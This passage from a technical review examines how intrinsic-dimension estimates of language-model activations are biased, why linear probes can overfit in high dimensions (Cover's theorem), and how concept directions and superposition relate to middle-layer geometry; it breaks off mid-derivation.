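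TwoNN's global estimate is a harmonic mean of the local dimensions, which gives more weight to low values. This is because a point in a region of dimension d contributes 1/d on average to TwoNN's sum of logarithms. If half the points lie in regions of dimension 10 and half in regions of dimension 40, the estimate is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/40) = 16. The average hides differences in local dimension that can be informative. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that in GPT-2 medium's token embeddings (the vectors with which the model starts), tokens with a low local dimension tend to have neighbours with related meanings.

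A change of regime partway through the network can also create a false peak. In the datasets that fall between the regimes, the estimate has a second, sharper peak in the late layers. Osman and colleagues attribute it to the clouds loosening there, so that the neighbours include other nouns. Cheng's and Baroni's teams also saw late peaks in some models. Those peaks could have the same cause, but the experiment with nouns doesn't establish this.

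The middle peak is different because it appears in both regimes. Even texts that end in the same word show it, so the high dimension can't come only from differences between words. The choice of scale therefore affects how high the estimates are but doesn't account for the peak.

### Why estimates are too low in high dimensions

Even within one regime, an estimate can be far from the true dimension. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested ten estimators on 24 shapes of known dimension, with 2,500 points from each. Four of the shapes were hypercubes:

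| True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | DANCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| 17 | 14.2 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| 24 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
| 70 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 70.6 |

The shortfall arises because even the nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. If N points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly in d dimensions, about N·r^d of them lie within a distance r of the centre, so the nearest is about N^(−1/d) away. For 2,500 points, this distance is 0.02 in two dimensions, 0.46 in ten and 0.89 in seventy. Most points also lie close to the surface of the ball, so much of the space around them is empty. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes, which lowers the estimate.

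DANCo corrects for this by simulation. For each candidate dimension, it generates as many points in a ball as the real sample has, then selects the dimension whose simulated points best match the data in the distances and angles between neighbours.

Schulte and Rügamer found the same bias with 5,000 points in balls of known dimension. Both TwoNN and MLE underestimated the dimension by more as the true dimension grew, and changing the number of neighbours in MLE did not remove the bias. The ambient dimension made little difference.

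This bias may also explain why datasets with fewer nouns have higher estimates within the local regime. Osman and colleagues conjecture that a larger cloud reveals more of the ways a word varies with context. But with k fixed, the k-th neighbour is also relatively closer in a cloud of 400 points than in one of 40, so the underestimate should be smaller in the larger cloud even if the word's activations vary in the same number of ways.

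Researchers often treat intrinsic dimension estimates as lower bounds and compare them across layers. The comparison is valid only if the bias is consistent enough that a higher estimate still indicates a higher true dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer argue that it isn't.

### The argument that dimension cannot rise

Their argument uses the pointwise dimension. For a point x, let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a randomly drawn point lies within a distance r of x. The pointwise dimension is

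d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

If the probability shrinks in proportion to r^d, the limit is d. TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all aim at this quantity.

A map f is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y. In other words, it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. All points within ρ of x then land within Lρ of f(x). The ball of radius Lρ around f(x) must therefore hold at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. Write ν for the distribution after the map. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative when ρ is small and so reverses the inequality, gives

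log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L)

As ρ approaches zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and log L becomes negligible by comparison, so the dimension at f(x) is at most the dimension at x. For example, a Lipschitz map can't turn a curve into a surface, though it can bend, fold or flatten it.

Most parts of a neural network are Lipschitz, including linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream, but standard self-attention is Lipschitz only on bounded inputs. Schulte and Rügamer note this in an appendix and restrict the theorem to bounded sets in such cases. The restriction matters little for most current language models, because normalisation before the attention module keeps its inputs bounded.

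According to the theorem, the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. But when Schulte and Rügamer used GRIDE to estimate it for 10,000 Wikipedia texts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates rose in the early layers of all three models. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension even in a relative sense.

### Separate pieces do not remove the conflict

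Perhaps the activations lie on many separate pieces, and the estimate rises because the pieces move relative to one another. The theorem covers this case too. The pointwise dimension depends only on a point's immediate surroundings, so the proof applies to each piece on its own. For a whole set, Schulte and Rügamer use the Hausdorff dimension, which also cannot rise under a Lipschitz map. The Hausdorff dimension of a finite union is that of its largest piece:

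dim(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ M_p) = max(dim M₁, dim M₂, …, dim M_p)

A thousand planes that point in unrelated directions can span two thousand linear dimensions, but their union still has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Estimates of intrinsic dimension can also be far from the true value. If half of a set's points lie in regions of dimension 10 and half in regions of dimension 40, the set's true dimension is 40, the larger of the two, but TwoNN gives 16.

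To check whether mixing groups causes the rise, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for one group at a time. They used ResNet-34, an image-recognition network, and seven categories of photographs with 500 images each. The estimates also rose over the layers within individual categories, and other image networks gave similar results. This agrees with the middle peak that Osman's team found within single words.

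The tendency to underestimate high dimensions doesn't explain the rise either. Huang and colleagues applied a calibrated estimator, a variant of DANCo that uses GRIDE's distance ratios, to ResNet-34 and three other image networks. Its estimates rose and fell over the layers, as those from TwoNN and MLE did, and peaked between 115 and 248, depending on the network. A version that treated the angles differently gave only 17 to 37 at the same layers, so the rise and fall is much more reliable than the estimated dimensions themselves.

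### What raises the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in the distances between neighbours. In the three language models, the distances to the 1st, 2nd, 4th and further neighbours, up to the 64th, grow from layer to layer. In the early layers, they grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the dimension estimate. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grow slightly faster, and the estimate falls a little.

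The average length of the activations (their distance from the origin) grows in nearly the same way, and the two researchers think it very likely drives the distances. They suggest this happens because a model has to add each text's context to the last activation, which moves the activations of different texts into different areas of the space.

Growth in activation length raises the estimate only if it adds differences between the texts. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves all the distance ratios, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. Suppose each point's first two neighbours are at distances of 1.00 and 1.10. TwoNN then gives 1/ln 1.10, or about 10. If a layer adds an unrelated vector to each activation, all the squared distances increase by about the same amount. With an increase of 3, the distances become 2.00 and 2.05, and the estimate rises to about 39.

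They rule out two other causes. The ambient dimension is 4,096 in every layer of these models, so it can't produce a change between layers. The cosine similarity between the activations of different texts, which measures how closely their directions agree, is also nearly constant until the last layer. It stays around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

The closest match to the estimates is the von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variance held by the principal components, the entropy is

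S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if one component holds all the variance and ln 40, about 3.7, if forty components share it equally. In the language models, the entropy rises steeply in the early layers and falls in the later ones, much as the estimated dimension does. Entropy and estimated dimension also follow similar curves in image networks, including vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose that the dimension estimates reflect how the variance is spread over linear directions.

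This reading is plausible, but it is based on curves that look alike, and the evidence includes no experiment that changes one quantity to see whether the other follows. The reading also has to be consistent with Lee's finding that shuffling text lowers the intrinsic dimension and raises the linear dimension. The two results are compatible if shuffling adds many weak components, which count towards a 99% cut-off but have little effect on the entropy. Measuring the entropy on shuffled text would test this.

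### How far the theorem applies to text

The theorem is correct, but it constrains the middle-layer peak in language models less than the conflict suggests, partly because it concerns the limit of vanishing distance. For example, if 10,000 points are spread over a ribbon one metre long and a thousandth of a millimetre wide, they are about a tenth of a millimetre apart, so an estimator can't detect the width and gives a dimension of about 1. If a map stretches the width a million times, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The map is Lipschitz and the true dimension is 2 throughout. The estimate rises because variation across the width, which was too small to affect the neighbours, is now large enough to matter. In the proof, the stretching appears as log L, which is negligible only in the limit.

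Schulte and Rügamer show that MLE and TwoNN converge to the pointwise dimension as the sample grows without limit, and they demonstrate the bias in finite samples. They do not treat the dimension at a fixed distance as worth measuring in its own right. Their conclusion that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension holds for the pointwise dimension reached in the limit, but a rising estimate can still correctly reflect that more variation has become detectable at the distances between the sampled texts.

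Another difficulty, which the two researchers address, is that text is discrete. There are only countably many finite texts, so a layer can produce only countably many activations, and a countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero. The pointwise dimension is also zero, because each possible activation has some fixed probability c, a ball of radius r around it has probability at least c, and log c / log r goes to zero as r shrinks. They argue that images are different because one image can change smoothly into another.

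The theorem is therefore of little use for language models. The distribution of text has a true dimension of zero in every layer, so this dimension can't rise, but it also can't distinguish one layer from another. Researchers can't detect the discreteness at the distances they measure, because they sample so few of the possible sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a typical study samples 10,000 of them. The sample itself has no true dimension, because, as *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) points out, a single curve can always pass through every point of a finite dataset. Only the distribution behind the data has an intrinsic dimension.

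The most serious problem is that the theorem requires each layer's activations to be a function of the previous layer's activations, but the last token's activation also depends on the activations at all earlier positions. Suppose that every text ends in the same token. In models that don't add position to the embedding, the last token's activations are identical before the first layer, so they form a single point of dimension zero. After the first layer, they differ because the preceding texts differ, and this variation appears without violating any Lipschitz bound.

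The theorem does apply to the activations of all positions taken together, which for 20 tokens form one point in a space of 81,920 dimensions. So the dimension of the activation at the last position can't exceed that of the whole sequence in a previous layer, though it could exceed that of the last position in that layer. The earlier statement that the true dimension provably cannot rise from layer to layer therefore holds only for the whole sequence.

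Schulte and Rügamer say they measure the last token's activation because it depends on earlier positions. They do not discuss what this dependence means for the theorem, and they describe the rise in estimated dimension in language models as a violation of it. Their ResNet experiments provide better evidence for their argument because they used the representation of the whole image, which avoids both the last-token problem and the discreteness of text. These experiments show that the estimated dimension can rise even when the true dimension cannot.

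### What a middle peak can still show

A peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers shows that, at the distances between the sampled texts, neighbouring activations differ by similar amounts along more directions than in the layers before and after. It doesn't show that the model has created new degrees of freedom. This reading makes the peak easier to reconcile with concept directions, because a layer can spread its variance more evenly and still keep sentiment along one direction, as in the Gaussian cloud.

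Several of the earlier comparisons are still valid as comparisons at a finite distance. Shuffling the tokens of a corpus leaves the mix of final tokens roughly the same, so a change in vocabulary doesn't explain why the peak disappears. The activations might still cluster more tightly by final token in shuffled text, which would push the estimate towards the local regime. Comparing the same-word fraction for normal and shuffled text would show whether this happens. This problem affects Baroni's nested sentences less, because the two versions share nearly all their words.

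Neither Osman's team nor Schulte and Rügamer trained probes, so their results don't show at which scale a concept direction exists. A direct test could use 25 final words with 400 texts each, half favourable and half unfavourable. At k = 128, the dimension estimate would be local because each word's group has more than 128 texts. A researcher could train a sentiment probe on the texts for 20 of the words, then test it separately within each of the other five groups. If the probe works there and the local dimension still peaks in the middle layers, the direction and the high dimension exist at the same scale, and something other than scale must explain how they coexist. If the probe separates favourable from unfavourable texts only when different final words are mixed, the explanation based on scale becomes much stronger.

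### Checks before comparing estimates

Differences in length between activations need a separate check because they can greatly inflate the dimension estimate. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) shows how this happens. Two embeddings of length ρ that point in unrelated directions are about 1.41ρ apart, but each is only about ρ from any vector close to the origin. If a table contains a cluster of very short vectors, the two nearest neighbours of most tokens are therefore in that cluster, at almost equal distances. The ratio of those distances is then close to 1, which makes the estimate much too high.

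In Pythia's embedding tables, the estimated dimension grew from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimate was between about 10 and 17 at every model size. Giving all the vectors the same length had much the same effect. This doesn't show that middle layers contain a similar cluster of short vectors, but checking for one takes little compute.

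Normalising lengths doesn't always work. In GLM-4.7's table, 485 vectors of almost zero length share one direction, so normalising collapses them onto a single point. The estimate was then 90, compared with 18 after the shortest vectors were removed. Estimators that use angles can instead underestimate the dimension when lengths vary. When Huang and colleagues gave the points of a seventy-dimensional cloud unequal lengths, DANCo's estimate fell to 23. It returned to 72 when they normalised the lengths.

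Before comparing two sets of texts or two layers, a researcher should therefore:

- **Match the samples per group.** Use the same total number of texts and the same number for each final word, task or topic. Work out k/m, which is below 1 in the local regime and at least 2 in the global one. Then check in each layer that the m − 1 nearest neighbours really do come from the point's own group.
- **Report several scales.** Give the estimates for a range of k on both sides of the switch, and say which neighbour k refers to. A peak that appears at only one scale may come from a change of regime.
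- **Normalise the lengths.** Subtract the average activation, divide each result by its length, and report the estimates before and after. If they differ greatly, look for a cluster of unusually short activations.
- **Simulate a known dimension.** Run the same estimator on a ball of known dimension with the same number of points, to see how large the underestimate is likely to be.

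## Establishing that a concept has a direction

The claim that sentiment lies along a direction needs as much checking as a dimension estimate, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels when the activations span enough dimensions. Researchers usually collect texts that differ in the concept, fit a direction to the model's activations on them, and test it on new texts, first of the same kind and then of a different kind. They then change activations along the direction to see whether the model's output changes.

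### Contrasting texts and two ways to fit a direction

The texts used to fit a concept's direction should differ in the concept and little else. If the concept is sentiment and the favourable reviews are longer than the unfavourable ones, or more of them end in an exclamation mark, the fitted direction may track length or punctuation. Pairs such as "The acting was superb" and "The acting was dreadful" help because the two sentences share their subject, length and grammar.

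The researcher also has to define the concept in terms that match how the model represents it. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a small GPT model, studied by Nanda and colleagues, that was trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A failed probe may therefore mean that the model holds the information in a different form from the one the researcher tested.

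The simplest candidate for the direction is the average activation of the favourable texts minus the average of the unfavourable ones. Logistic regression instead looks for the weights w and offset b that minimise

Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is +1 for a favourable text and −1 for an unfavourable one. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation is z + v and the second is v, where z is sentiment (+1 or −1) and v is something unrelated that varies widely, such as how formal the text is. The average activations for positive and negative text differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means lies along (1, 0). Projecting onto it gives z + v, which varies mostly with formality. Projecting onto (1, −1) gives z exactly, and logistic regression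 finds a direction close to this one. The two directions can be far from parallel and both be correct, because the difference of means describes how activations move when the concept changes, while logistic regression finds a direction for reading the concept that cancels other variation.

### Why training accuracy proves little

A linear probe on D-dimensional activations has D + 1 adjustable numbers, the D weights in w and the offset b. Given D + 1 activations, each labelled +1 or −1, the equations w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ have a solution whatever the labels are, provided the activations are in general position. Here that means no flat subspace of fewer than D dimensions contains them all. The hyperplane w·h + b = 0, a flat boundary, then separates the activations labelled +1 from those labelled −1. With 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit random labels on a thousand film reviews perfectly.

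Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings that a hyperplane can separate when there are more points. For N points in general position, and allowing an offset, the number is

C(N, D) = 2 [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D) ]

out of 2^N possible labellings. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the first N points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if one of the separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

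C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D−1)

and applying this repeatedly produces the sum. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those that group opposite corners together.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the change from easy to impossible is abrupt:

| Number of texts | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
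|---|---|
| 4,097 or fewer | 100% |
| 8,000 | About 98% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | About 1% |

The halfway point comes at two texts per adjustable number, which Cover proposes as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

He also asked what a perfect fit implies about a new point. The new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels put it on opposite sides. With a thousand training reviews in 4,096 dimensions, every new review in general position is ambiguous, because some hyperplane fits all 1,001 reviews whichever label the new one gets. Adding texts reduces the ambiguity slowly. For random labels, his formula implies that it takes about 45,000 training texts before only a tenth of new texts are ambiguous.

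Probes still work on new reviews. Cover mentions two reasons that he leaves out of his analysis: patterns of the same category tend to cluster, and training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. Testing whether this happens for a particular concept requires held-out texts, but not many. On 500 held-out reviews, half of them favourable, a probe that had only fitted noise would score about 50% with a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a score of 90%. A researcher who tries all 32 layers and reports the best one should choose the layer on one held-out set and measure its accuracy on another.

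### The limit depends on linear dimension

The D in Cover's formula is the number of dimensions that the activations span. If they all lie in a flat subspace of 1,000 dimensions, a probe can fit arbitrary labels for only 1,001 points in general position there, even if each activation has 4,096 coordinates. We might expect a low intrinsic dimension to impose a similar limit, but it doesn't. Consider the curve

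γ(t) = (t, t², t³, …, t^D)

A single number t locates every point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. A probe applied to a point on the curve computes

w·γ(t) + b = b + w₁t + w₂t² + … + w_D t^D

which is a polynomial of degree at most D with freely adjustable coefficients. Some polynomial of this kind passes through any D + 1 chosen values at D + 1 different values of t. A probe can therefore give D + 1 points on the curve any labels at all. Cover uses maps of this sort for a different purpose, to turn curved boundaries between patterns into flat ones in a larger space.

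We can also count the separable labellings on this curve directly. A polynomial of degree D changes sign at most D times, so a hyperplane can separate a labelling exactly when the label switches at most D times along the curve. With N points ordered by t, the label can switch in any of the N − 1 gaps between neighbouring points. Counting the ways to choose up to D of these gaps, with either label first, gives Cover's sum. The curve therefore allows as many separable labellings as points scattered through all D dimensions.

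In the forty-dimensional Gaussian cloud from earlier, a probe can fit arbitrary labels for only 41 points. On this curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and D = 4,096, it can fit them for 4,097 points. Training accuracy can therefore rise from one layer to the next just because the linear dimension rises, regardless of how the intrinsic dimension changes.

The usual cut-off at 99% of the variance is only a rough guide to the limit. A probe trained without a penalty on its weights can make full use of directions that hold almost none of the variance, because it can give them very large weights, but these directions hardly matter when the penalty is strong.

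### Decodable concepts and abstract ones

Success on held-out texts shows that a concept is decodable in texts like those used for training, but not that the concept has one direction that works everywhere. Suppose a dataset contains favourable and unfavourable reviews of films and of restaurants, and that the activations of each of the four groups cluster around a random position. A probe trained on all four groups would separate favourable from unfavourable reviews and pass the held-out test, even though the positions for favourable film reviews and favourable restaurant reviews are unrelated. Another probe would do equally well at separating favourable film reviews and unfavourable restaurant reviews from the other two groups.

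In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) proposed a stricter test for brain recordings. They train a linear decoder on some conditions and test it on conditions left out of training. For a language model, this could mean fitting a direction to film reviews alone and using it to classify restaurant reviews. They call the decoder's accuracy on the new conditions cross-condition generalisation performance, and they call a variable abstract if this accuracy is significantly higher than it would be if the conditions were at random positions in activity space.

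A small calculation shows how the result depends on geometry. Let a = ±1 stand for sentiment and b = ±1 for topic, and place the average activation of each group at

(a, b, δab)

When δ = 0, the four averages form a square. Sentiment and topic have perpendicular directions, but no linear probe can recover the product ab, because it would have to separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. A positive δ raises two opposite corners and lowers the other two, so the points no longer lie in a plane and a linear probe can separate them into any two groups.

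The film reviews (b = +1) have averages (1, 1, δ) for favourable reviews and (−1, 1, −δ) for unfavourable ones, so a sentiment direction fitted to them lies along (1, 0, δ). Projecting the restaurant averages onto this direction gives 1 − δ² for favourable reviews and −(1 − δ²) for unfavourable ones, so the direction carries over as long as δ is less than 1. With δ = 0.5, the projections are ±0.75 for restaurants and ±1.25 for films, and the product ab is also readable. At δ = 1, the four points are equally far from one another, as random positions in high dimensions nearly are, and the direction learned from films no longer separates favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones.

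When δ exceeds 1, the signs reverse and accuracy falls below 50%. This also occurs in real recordings. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder trained to tell whether participants' own position was on the left or right of a screen was 73% accurate for the position of prey they had chosen, but 32% accurate, significantly below chance, for prey they had not chosen. Such a low score means that the variable has a related direction pointing the opposite way, not simply that the decoder failed to generalise.

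### Abstract directions alongside high dimension

Bernardi and colleagues designed an experiment to find out which variables are abstract and how many other distinctions the same neurons can support. They recorded 1,378 neurons from two monkeys, in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas (the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex). The list of these neurons' firing rates corresponds to a language model's activation vector. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images, the correct response brought a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed without warning.

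Four images, each under two sets of rules, or contexts, make eight conditions. These can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, three of which correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. The team trained ordinary decoders for all 35 divisions, then ran the cross-condition test for each, averaging over the possible choices of training conditions.

Just before the image affected the neurons, nearly all 35 divisions of the previous trial's conditions were decodable in every area, but very few passed the cross-condition test for abstraction. Context and reward passed in all three areas. Action passed in the two prefrontal areas but failed in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could still decode it there. The gap between the two measures was largest after the image appeared, when context could be decoded from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90%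 accuracy but cross-condition accuracy was at chance.

The team measured dimension as the average accuracy of linear decoders over all 35 divisions, which they call shattering dimensionality. If the eight averages formed a cube, with perpendicular directions for context, reward and action, all three variables would be abstract. But a plane can divide the corners of a cube into equal groups in only 7 of the 35 ways, whereas eight points in general position in seven dimensions allow all 35. The measured average was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image took effect and between 0.88 and 0.89 afterwards. For each area, the team simulated 100 box-shaped arrangements that matched the observed cross-condition accuracies, and the measured value was higher than in any of them. Abstract directions and high dimension therefore coexist in these recordings, much as they do in the lifted square when δ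 is 0.5.

The team found the same combination in a small artificial network trained to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were above 4. In its second hidden layer, linear decoders could read all 35 divisions of the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two divisions that the network had learned to report passed the cross-condition test. An ordinary probe on that layer would therefore have identified the other 33 as concepts, although they played no part in the task.

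Evidence that the abstract format matters for behaviour is weaker. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, the cross-condition accuracy for context was lower by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the area. Ordinary decoding accuracy was lower by 5 to 7 points, but this drop had a much larger margin of error and was not significant, so the data don't establish that the two measures behave differently.

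The experiment addresses only the linear version of the apparent conflict in language models. It shows that an abstract direction can exist in a representation with more than one dimension per variable. It doesn't measure the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of individual trials, because shattering dimensionality describes how the eight averages are arranged, and eight averages span at most seven dimensions. There is also a limit to how far dimension can rise without weakening abstraction. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that the dimension of cortical activity rose during high-frequency stimulation while cross-condition accuracy fell, as the lifted square would predict for a growing δ.

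Cheng and colleagues used probes to show that sentiment is decodable at the peak of intrinsic dimension. To test whether the representation of sentiment there is also abstract, one could train a probe on film reviews and test it on restaurant reviews, then do the reverse. Abstraction may develop gradually. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that, in monkeys learning a new task, neurons' preferences for one context over another did not carry over between two sets of stimuli at first (r = −0.15), but did after learning (r = 0.37). Pythia's published checkpoints would allow a similar comparison during a language model's training.

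### How many dimensions a concept takes

A direction can pass all these tests and still capture only part of a concept. For example, probes for the seven days on the helix described earlier would find seven working directions that all lie in one plane. The number of working probes is therefore a poor guide to the dimension of the concept subspace. A better start is to average the activations for each day, subtract the overall mean and compute the principal components of the seven averages. These averages could span up to six dimensions, but they span only two if they lie on a circle.

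Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, worked out when it makes sense to treat several dimensions as a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, so a map of places could be two one-dimensional features. Dog breeds could be parts that are never active together, with a separate direction for each breed. A circle is irreducible, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information however the team rotated the axes.

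Grouping similar directions from a sparse autoencoder revealed circles in GPT-2 for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. In most cases, the circle appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, which set the circle's radius, so the whole shape resembled a cone and took up three dimensions.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 prompts about days and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The team fitted a plane to the activations on the starting day's token, in which the seven days lay on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position in this plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted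 the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as substituting the entire activation from a prompt with that day.

Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points that don't correspond to any day, at various angles and distances from the centre of the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which is strong evidence that the model uses both dimensions together. The researchers still regard the circle as linear in a wider sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace.

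The circle of weekdays adds little to a layer's intrinsic dimension. Like a yes-or-no concept, it mostly splits the activations into separate clusters, one for each day. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" fall between the Monday and Tuesday clusters, but this variation around the circle could add at most one dimension.

It is unclear how common such features are. Apart from days, months and years, the team found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They say that other such features might be rare or might need more than two dimensions, or that their method might have missed them.

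Other concepts may need far more than two dimensions. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) measured how much of a concept a probe can read inside a chosen subspace and how much it can still read outside it. In short biographies processed by BERT, an older language model, a probe could read as much about a person's gender from one dimension as from the whole activation. For the person's profession, which had 28 possible values, subspaces of about 28 dimensions were also sufficient. This is an upper bound, because the paper based the subspace size on the number of professions and did not search for the smallest subspace that works.

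Logistic regression and LEACE, a method for removing a concept from activations, found different directions for gender. Either direction was enough to recover all the readable information. A new probe could still read gender after the logistic regression direction was removed, but could read almost nothing about gender after the LEACE direction was removed. The model stores gender redundantly, so it is safer to speak of "a gender direction" than "the gender direction". Conclusions about the angle between two concepts may also depend on the method used to find their directions.

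Naowarat and colleagues found the largest subspaces in HuBERT, a speech model. A 40-dimensional subspace fitted to 40 speakers worked poorly for telling apart 40 others. With 1,172 speakers, the results kept improving as the subspace grew to 700 dimensions, although it then also contained information about the sounds being spoken. A concept with a fixed set of values can fit in few dimensions, but the apparent size of a concept with an open-ended set, such as speaker identity, depends on how many values the researcher samples. For this reason, the team uses three separate datasets, one to fit the subspace, one to train the probe and one to test it.

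### Proofs for the last layer, evidence from the middle

There is a mathematical reason to expect concept directions, but it applies to the last layer. A language model gives each token y in its vocabulary a score h·u_y, where h is the last layer's activation and u_y is a fixed vector for that token. It then makes the token's probability proportional to e^(h·u_y). For two possible next tokens, such as "king" and "queen", this gives

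ln [P(king) / P(queen)] = h·(u_king − u_queen)

The difference between a model's scores for "king" and "queen" is the dot product of its final-layer activation with u_king − u_queen, the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Park et al. built on this formula to define what it means for a concept such as gender to have a direction, using pairs of words that differ only in that concept. Jiang et al. built on it to give theoretical reasons why training to predict the next token promotes linear structure. Neither argument extends to a middle layer, because nonlinear attention modules and MLPs lie between its activation and the scores.

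Experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, probes and interventions for sentiment and toxicity work best around the middle of the network and less well towards the end. Probe accuracy for places and dates stops improving about halfway through. In a model with 28 layers, probes and interventions for several properties, including truthfulness and flattery, worked best at layer 15.

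The proofs cover concepts that amount to a choice between next tokens, whereas most probes test for properties of the preceding text, so the theory and the experiments may partly concern different things. The sentiment of a review, for example, may matter little for its next word. Since the final layers have to produce a prediction, this could explain why sentiment fades in those layers, but it doesn't explain why models represent sentiment linearly at all.

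Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map can take a model from a country to its capital but not from a company to its chief executive. They also found that such maps tend to exist for relations whose terms often occur together in the training text, though according to the survey, nobody has shown that this link is causal.

Lee and colleagues warn that perpendicular concept directions are weak evidence that a model represents the concepts separately, though researchers sometimes use them this way. Park's group had reported that the directions of concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular after a rescaling of the space. Golechha and Nandi then observed that even random concepts can be nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in D dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√D. In 4,096 dimensions, the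 standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.02 between the directions for sentiment and toxicity could easily arise by chance.

Directions fitted to real activations tend to have larger cosines by chance than random vectors do, because a few tens of directions account for most of the activations' variance. Splitting a set of texts into random halves twice, and taking the difference of means each time, gives two directions whose cosine is typically about 1/√P, where P is the participation ratio. With P = 25 this is 0.2, more than ten times the value for random vectors in the full space. The simplest way to find the baseline is to shuffle the labels many times, fit pairs of directions and record their cosines. If the cosine between two concept directions is well outside the range of these shuffled cosines, this suggests either that the model represents the concepts as related, or that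 the texts chosen for one concept also differ in the other.

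## Testing superposition as the explanation

A language model that uses superposition can keep far more concepts readable than it has dimensions, because any one text involves only a few of those concepts. To test whether superposition explains the middle layers, we can write it as a simple model, derive the dimensions and probe errors that model implies, and compare them with the measurements.

### Activations as sparse sums

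Suppose that a language model represents F features, and that feature i has a direction φᵢ, a vector of length 1 in D dimensions. Each text activates only s of the features, and its activation is

h = sum of αᵢφᵢ over the s active features

where αᵢ is the strength of feature i. This is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with the added assumption that s is much smaller than F. If F is greater than D, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and the features are in superposition.

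If the strengths vary continuously and the s directions are linearly independent, the activations of texts with the same active features fill a flat piece of s dimensions, so the local dimension is s. Random directions are almost always independent when s is at most D. Another set of active features gives another flat piece, so the activations form a union of subspaces. These pieces lie in the span of all F directions, so the linear dimension is at most the smaller of F and D.

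For example, if D = 4,096, F = 100,000 and s = 50, the intrinsic dimension is 50 and the linear dimension can reach 4,096. Real middle layers are similar, with an intrinsic dimension in the tens and a linear dimension in the thousands. The next step is to check that each feature can still be read along one direction.

### How much the features interfere

Projecting the activation onto the direction of feature i gives

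φᵢ·h = αᵢ + sum of αⱼ(φⱼ·φᵢ) over the other active features

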